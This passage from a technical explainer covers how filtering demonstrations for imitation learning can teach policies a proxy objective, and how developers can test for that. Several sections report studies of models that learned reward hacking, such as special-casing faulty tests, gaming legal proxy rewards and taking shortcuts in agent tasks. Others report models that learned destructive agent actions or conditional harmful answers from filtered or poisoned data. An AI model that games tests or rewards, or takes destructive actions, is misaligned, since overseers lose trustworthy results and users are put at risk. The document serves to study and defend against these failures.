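Every group-based remedy requires the developer to know who belongs to which group. A company may know its drivers' ages, but people who write web pages are usually anonymous. Guessing a writer's race from dialect is unreliable, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking authors' demographics at scale would amount to invasive surveillance. Topics and behaviors are easier to label and raise fewer objections.

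Training several policies avoids the need to choose one mixture. Gururangan and colleagues suggest abandoning the idea of a single general-purpose body of text, since the best text depends on what the model is for. For driving, a company could let each passenger choose between a patient policy and a brisk one. Each policy would learn from fewer clips, and in the example the brisk one would wait at only 7% of crossings, affecting pedestrians who had no say in the choice.

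## Testing the trained policy for a proxy objective

A trained policy can pursue the wrong aim even if the developer checked every demonstration that passed the filter and found nothing wrong. Measuring retention rates won't always reveal this, so the developer also has to test how the policy behaves.

### Honest solutions that taught cheating

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems along with the tests its code had to pass. One test in each problem was wrong. Code could pass it only by treating that particular input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. They made the training data in three steps:

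1. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and collected its reasoning and code. Under this instruction, 28% of its answers were hacks.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected answers that weren't hacks, and removed any hacks that remained. Another language model judged the answers. Azarbal also read many of them and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The final dataset had 146 honest solutions.
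3. They trained the model on these solutions with the instruction deleted.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. When the researchers trained on honest solutions but kept the instruction, hacking fell. Training without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. A commenter objected that the model trained with the instruction may have learned to hack only when told to.

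The reasoning behind the honest solutions was unusual. In half of them it mentioned the tests, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. In one problem, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered working around the test, then wrote correct code. The filter checked only the code, so this reasoning stayed in the training data. The instruction that would have explained the reasoning was missing, so the model learned it as the normal way to approach a problem.

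The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They did not train on the code without the reasoning, which would have shown how much the reasoning mattered.

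Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar effect with less visible evidence of it in the data. They trained a model to prefer deleting things, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks such as listing files. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "clean", and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. Given an ambiguous task, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the copy chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time across three training runs (range 8.8% to 59.8%), versus 1.2% for the original. A control experiment showed that some of the increase came from this kind of training in general. That part disappeared when the model could investigate before acting, but the rest did not.

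Here the retention rate did signal a problem. The filter kept 64, 127 and 245 plans in the three runs of 400 plans each, but at least 397 in the controls. A developer who read only the surviving plans would have missed this signal.

Models produced the demonstrations in both experiments, and human demonstrations differ in ways that could change the results. A driving log, for example, contains no written reasoning that a filter could miss. Part of the effect may require the teacher and student to be the same model, though the GPT-4o result suggests that not all of it does. But people also work under instructions and incentives that the log doesn't record. Suppose a company pays its support staff per reply, then discards every incorrect reply. The remaining replies are correct but hurried, and a model trained on them may learn never to ask a follow-up question. The company could test this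 by paying half the staff by the hour and comparing models trained on the correct replies from each half.

### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also learn to choose the right action by relying on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of what prompted it. This is called *causal confusion*. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the bowl instead of the cup, and then fail when someone moves the bowl.

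*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identified the problem and proposed learning policies for many possible causal explanations, then intervening to find the correct one. The paper tested this only in simplified settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen et al., 2020) studied a common case in which the policy repeats the demonstrator's previous action. Suppose a one-minute drive has 600 frames and the driver brakes once. Repeating the previous action is correct in all but the two frames where braking starts and ends, so a policy that does this scores 99.7%, but it never starts to brake when it drives the car itself.

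This is why a closed-loop test, in which the policy itself drives, can expose faults that comparison with a log misses. The problem persists in current systems. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the gap between good scores on logs and poor closed-loop driving to causal confusion. Its method outperformed earlier ones and completed 48.6% of the scenarios in a difficult closed-loop benchmark.

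Filtering can create a misleading cue that the full data didn't contain. Suppose a pedestrian waits at a crossing in 100 sunny and 100 rainy clips, and drivers brake in half of each group. The filter keeps only 20% of the rainy clips with braking, because braking on a wet road feels rougher, and 60% of all the other clips. Drivers then brake in 30 of the 60 remaining sunny clips but only 10 of the 40 remaining rainy ones, so rain has become a cue not to brake for pedestrians.

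The developer can sometimes fix such a cue by rebalancing the data. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Horizontal pulls in the demonstrations usually had a white background, so the robot often pulled horizontally when it saw white, and it succeeded 44% of the time. CUPID, the influence-based method described earlier, identified the demonstrations responsible, and rebalancing them raised success to 84%. *GABRIL* (2025) describes another approach, which uses recordings of the demonstrator's gaze to steer the policy toward relevant parts of the image.

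### Scoring an outcome the filter never used

The simplest test for a proxy is to measure the policy on a second outcome that the filtering did not use. If both the rating and the second outcome rise compared with an unfiltered clone, the rating is probably a useful guide at that cut-off. If the rating rises but the second outcome stays flat, the policy has learned something that raters like but that doesn't affect the second outcome. If the second outcome falls while the rating rises, this suggests that the policy improves the rating at the expense of what the developer wanted.

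In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning earned a rising proxy reward while its accuracy on 320 unseen examples fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Reinforcement learning optimizes a reward more strongly than one round of filtering does, so this result is better evidence that accuracy can fall as the proxy rises than of how often filtering causes this.

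The second outcome is also a proxy, and should have different weaknesses from the first. For a policy filtered by NAVSIM score, another formula based on the same map and labels is a poor choice because it also can't measure which way a child is looking. The developer also must not use the second outcome to choose between policies, since that would make it part of the selection.

For driving, the obvious second outcomes are too rare or dangerous to measure only on the road. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that a closed-loop simulator ranked six driving policies in the same order as real-vehicle tests, with correlations of magnitude 0.88 for hazardous lane changes and 0.84 for late braking. This is encouraging, but with only six policies, the 0.84 is statistically compatible with a true correlation as low as about 0.1.

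### A worked sweep of the cut-off

Training models at several cut-offs, recommended earlier as a way to choose one, can also reveal a proxy objective if the developer plots the second outcome beside the rating. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 support replies that raters graded out of ten. It trains models on different shares of these replies and gives each model the same 1,000 new questions. Raters grade the answers, and product specialists who had no part in the filter check whether the answers are correct.

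| Training data | Average grade | Correct answers | Correct after training on a random sample of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 replies | 6.0 | 74% | 74% |
| Top 50% | 6.6 | 78% | 74% |
| Top 25% | 7.0 | 79% | 73% |
| Top 10% | 7.4 | 75% | 72% |
| Top 5% | 7.6 | 69% | 71% |

Between the top 25% and the top 10%, the grade keeps rising but correctness falls by 4 points. Models trained on random samples lose only 1 point over the same range, so having less data probably explains only about a quarter of the fall. A company that looked only at grades would choose the model trained on the top 5%, even though filtering by rating has made it less accurate than a model trained on random replies.

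With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 1.9 points if their errors are independent. The 4-point fall is therefore only just detectable, while the 10-point fall from 79% to 69% is clear. The top-50% and top-25% models are practically tied, which favors the milder cut-off. Training each model several times would show whether the pattern holds across training runs.

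Part of this is visible before any training. Let $Q(u)$ be the average second outcome of demonstrations at rank $u$ of the rating, where 0 is the worst and 1 the best. If the developer keeps the top fraction $q$, the kept demonstrations average

$$G(q)=\frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1}Q(u)\,du, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\frac{dG}{dq}=\frac{G(q)-Q(1-q)}{q}.$$

A slightly stricter cut-off raises the average only if the demonstrations it removes do worse on average than those that remain. A developer can check this by having specialists grade some demonstrations from each band of ratings, including the top one. Grading doesn't replace retraining, because demonstrations can succeed through luck that a policy can't copy.

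### How strict a filter the ratings can support

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models. They trained *reward models*, which predict how people would rate an answer, and used a separate "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgment. As they optimized harder against the trained models, the gold-standard reward rose and then fell. This happened with both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

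Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that when the fall occurs depends on the rating's largest errors. As in the earlier simulation of firms, stricter selection keeps helping if the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, but long-tailed errors eventually return quality to the average. For errors between these two cases, the benefit levels off. Quality can drop below average if bad answers get the most erratic ratings.

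Gui and colleagues then tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. In the worst case, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random. They also warn against assuming that, where accuracy rises with stricter selection, it will keep rising beyond the strictest selection tested.

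The amount of rating data sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, considered ratings based on $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method that stays within a distance $K$ of the original policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

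where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the question at hand. Keeping the top fraction $q$ of the answers to each question moves the policy a distance of $\log(1/q)$. The limit therefore stops rising once $1/q$ reaches $1+2pM$. If $pM$ is 10, that happens at about the top 5%, and anything stricter adds risk without raising the possible gain. Doubling the possible gain would require $pM$ to grow from 10 to about 97,000, along with a much stricter filter.

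The formula's shape closely fitted the results of Aouad and colleagues' experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. But a large language model supplied the preferences, so the fit doesn't show how human raters' shared biases would change the curve. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), collecting fresh ratings as the policy changes can slow the divergence, but each round helps less than the one before.

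### Situations where the rating and the goal disagree

In most recorded situations, the rating and the goal favor the same action, so good behavior there doesn't reveal which one the policy learned. The developer has to construct situations where they differ. This could be a clear road with a child at the curb looking the wrong way for a driving policy, or a question whose honest answer is that nobody knows yet for a support model.

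Each test should be a pair of scenarios that differ in one feature, such as whether a child is standing at the curb. If the car slows down only when the child is there, it is responding to the child. If it slows down both times, it may just drive slowly in general. The developer should also run the test on a policy cloned from the unfiltered demonstrations. If both policies fail to slow down for the child, the demonstrators probably had that habit already, but if only the filtered policy fails, the filter is the likely cause.

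*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used such conflicts to test robot policies. One policy, GR00T-N1.6, followed 100% of the spatial instructions but only 5% of those that required it to identify an object by meaning. It had learned to move down whenever the instruction contained the word "red", wherever the red object was. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that some models are much more prone to visual shortcuts than others, and that a measurement inside the network, made without running the robot, correlates with how prone a model is. It also describes a training method that often eliminated the shortcuts.

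Another option is to remove the suspected cue and see whether performance collapses. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems that contained a hint. The model learned to copy the hint and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it. Hard cases matter in this test because models may rely more on shortcuts there. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models in games with planted shortcuts, and most used the shortcuts more as the games got harder.

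Some tests should also resemble the training data that might have caused the fault. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to a standard set of questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none for a road trip. A driving policy that learned dangerous overtaking only from rural clips could likewise pass every test in a city.

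Even if the policy makes no wrong choices in 50 independent trials, its true error rate could be as high as 6%. The trials also cover only the conflicts that their designers thought to include.

### Filtering again with different raters

The fourth test measures how much the policy depends on who rated the demonstrations. A second group of raters grades the same demonstrations, and the developer uses the new ratings to select the same share as before and trains a new policy on that selection. The developer then compares how the two policies behave, because policies with similar average scores can behave differently.

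Two policies will differ somewhat even if the raters are alike. To measure this difference, the developer can split one group of raters in half and train a policy on each half's selections. Suppose the two policies from a panel of motorists leave cyclists 1.4 and 1.5 meters of space, while a policy from a panel of cyclists leaves 1.9 meters. The extra space then probably reflects the cyclists' judgment.

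If all three policies behave alike, the choice between these groups matters little, but the two groups may share a bias. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward models learned from human preferences relied on the wrong cues, even with many comparisons. This happened with every method of collecting preferences that the researchers tried.

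### Hard rules outside the filter

A developer who finds a proxy can fix the rating and retrain, but three other remedies apply during training. The first is to set absolute requirements separately from the rating, so that a high rating can't outweigh them. For example, a developer could discard every clip in which the car passes within a meter of a cyclist, however high its rating. *ClawTrack* (2026) applies a similar rule to recordings of AI agents, keeping one only if the result is correct and a separate score for the process is at least 0.65, which removes some lucky successes. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) also judges the process, because a successful recording may have relied on a leaked answer.

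The two experiments at the start of this section are evidence against relying on such rules, because both enforced a strict rule on the training data and the trained models broke it anyway. Telling the policy the rule may not be enough either. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classed 57.1% of the agents' final solutions as reward hacking. A prompt about valid methods reduced this by only about 6 percentage points. Software that blocks forbidden actions at run time doesn't depend on what the policy learned, but it has to recognize those actions, which is much easier for a missed stop sign than for a misleading answer.

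### Rejected examples as labeled negatives

The developer can also keep the rejected demonstrations and train the policy to avoid them. One version maximizes

$$\sum_{\text{kept}}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;-\;\beta\sum_{\text{rejected}}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the rejected examples count. This uses information that a filter throws away, but it also strengthens any bias in the rating. In the first section's example, raters passed 60 of the 200 replies that admitted uncertainty and 480 of the other 800, and the filtered clone admitted uncertainty 11% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, the net weights are $60 - 0.25 \times 140 = 25$ and $480 - 0.25 \times 320 = 400$, so the rate falls to 6%. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.43, the first weight is negative and training drives such admissions toward zero.

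The evidence for using failures comes mostly from methods that imitate their useful parts. As in robotics, keeping only successes can remove examples of recovery, according to *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work through a command line. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) inserted hints where the demonstrator, another model, got stuck on mathematics problems it couldn't solve alone. Training the student on only the demonstrator's unaided successes barely changed its score on the AIME exam, from 60.6% to 59.9%. Adding the hinted solutions and removing faulty ones raised the score by more than 4 points. But students that saw more hints in training repeated themselves more and gave themselves more hints.

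*Hint Tuning* (2026) favors training on all 1,000 of its reasoning examples over the 421 with correct answers, because filtering removed many long attempts at hard problems. The full set was also more than twice as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the failures. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) argues instead that imitating an expert's failed reasoning adds noise and destabilizes training. It imitates only the expert's successes and takes negative examples from the policy's own attempts, which better reflect the mistakes the policy is likely to make.

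### Changing the training instructions

Azarbal and colleagues' result suggests a third remedy. Deleting the instruction that explained a trait made the model show the trait by default, so adding such an instruction might prevent this. Tan and colleagues (2025) and Wichers and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in two papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. During training, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when the model is used. For the support replies, the instruction might be "Sound certain even when you aren't." The model can then match the examples with less change to its general behavior.

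Both papers found that this can suppress the trait. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction has to fit the trait. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicit the trait more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterward, so a developer can screen candidate instructions without training a model on each one. The method can have side effects. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, inoculating a model against answering in Spanish changed how strongly it learned to write in capitals.

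The more serious objection is that prompts may still elicit the trait after training. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation instruction brought it back, as did harmless instructions of a similar form and instructions with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the model trained on its own answers or on examples with reasoning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to revive a trait produce internal states similar to those from the inoculation instruction, so developers can use this similarity to choose which prompts to test. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), inoculating only part of the data led to less leakage of the unwanted trait than the ordinary method in all 36 comparisons, 33 of them statistically clear.

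All of this evidence comes from language models. A driving policy may not take written instructions, but a developer could add an input for the demonstrator's circumstances, such as whether the driver was paid per trip, and set it to "no" when the policy is used. This is a form of conditioning, so the policy would still be able to drive like someone in a hurry.

### When curation silently encodes a proxy

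A filter encodes a proxy objective when the rating rewards a behavior for reasons the developer doesn't share, demonstrators differ in how much they show that behavior, and the policy can reproduce the difference. Rolling stops meet all three conditions under the original NAVSIM score.

Even when the rating is sound, the demonstrations that pass the filter can share some other trait, such as the support staff's formality or GPT-4o-mini's focus on tests. The policy can learn to show that trait by default if its inputs don't include what caused it.

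A developer who checks the policy only with the rating that selected its data won't detect the proxy, because the policy will appear to improve as long as the rating rises. The proxy isn't written into the objective either, so a reviewer who reads the training code will see only an instruction to imitate good examples.

### What developers should publish

Azarbal and colleagues' post shows how disclosure can help. When one commenter asked to see ten random training examples, the researchers published them and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. The request also led them to measure how often the reasoning mentioned tests. When another commenter doubted that the data was free of hacks, Azarbal pointed to the published datasets and the code for the judge so anyone could check.

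To make similar checks possible, the developer of a filtered policy should publish:

- the rating's formula or the raters' instructions, and how the developer recruited the raters
- every filter in the order it ran, with its cut-off and the reason for choosing it
- the number of demonstrations before and after each filter, with retention rates by group, situation and behavior
- the conditions under which people made the demonstrations, including their pay, instructions and any bonus for high ratings (for a model's demonstrations, the full prompt)
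- a random sample of kept and discarded demonstrations, with their ratings
- the results of the cut-off sweep and the other tests, including failures, and the date when the developer chose the second outcome

In its account, Li Auto reports only part of this list. It states that it chose 3% of its owners and roughly describes the standard it used, but not how many city drivers that standard removed.

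Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of these items. Driving video can identify people, and a competitor could copy a good set of rater instructions. An independent auditor could examine the discarded clips under a confidentiality agreement, while the company publishes the counts. Demonstrators might also game a rule they know about, as some Tesla owners did with the Safety Score. The company can avoid this by publishing the rule after it finishes collecting the data.
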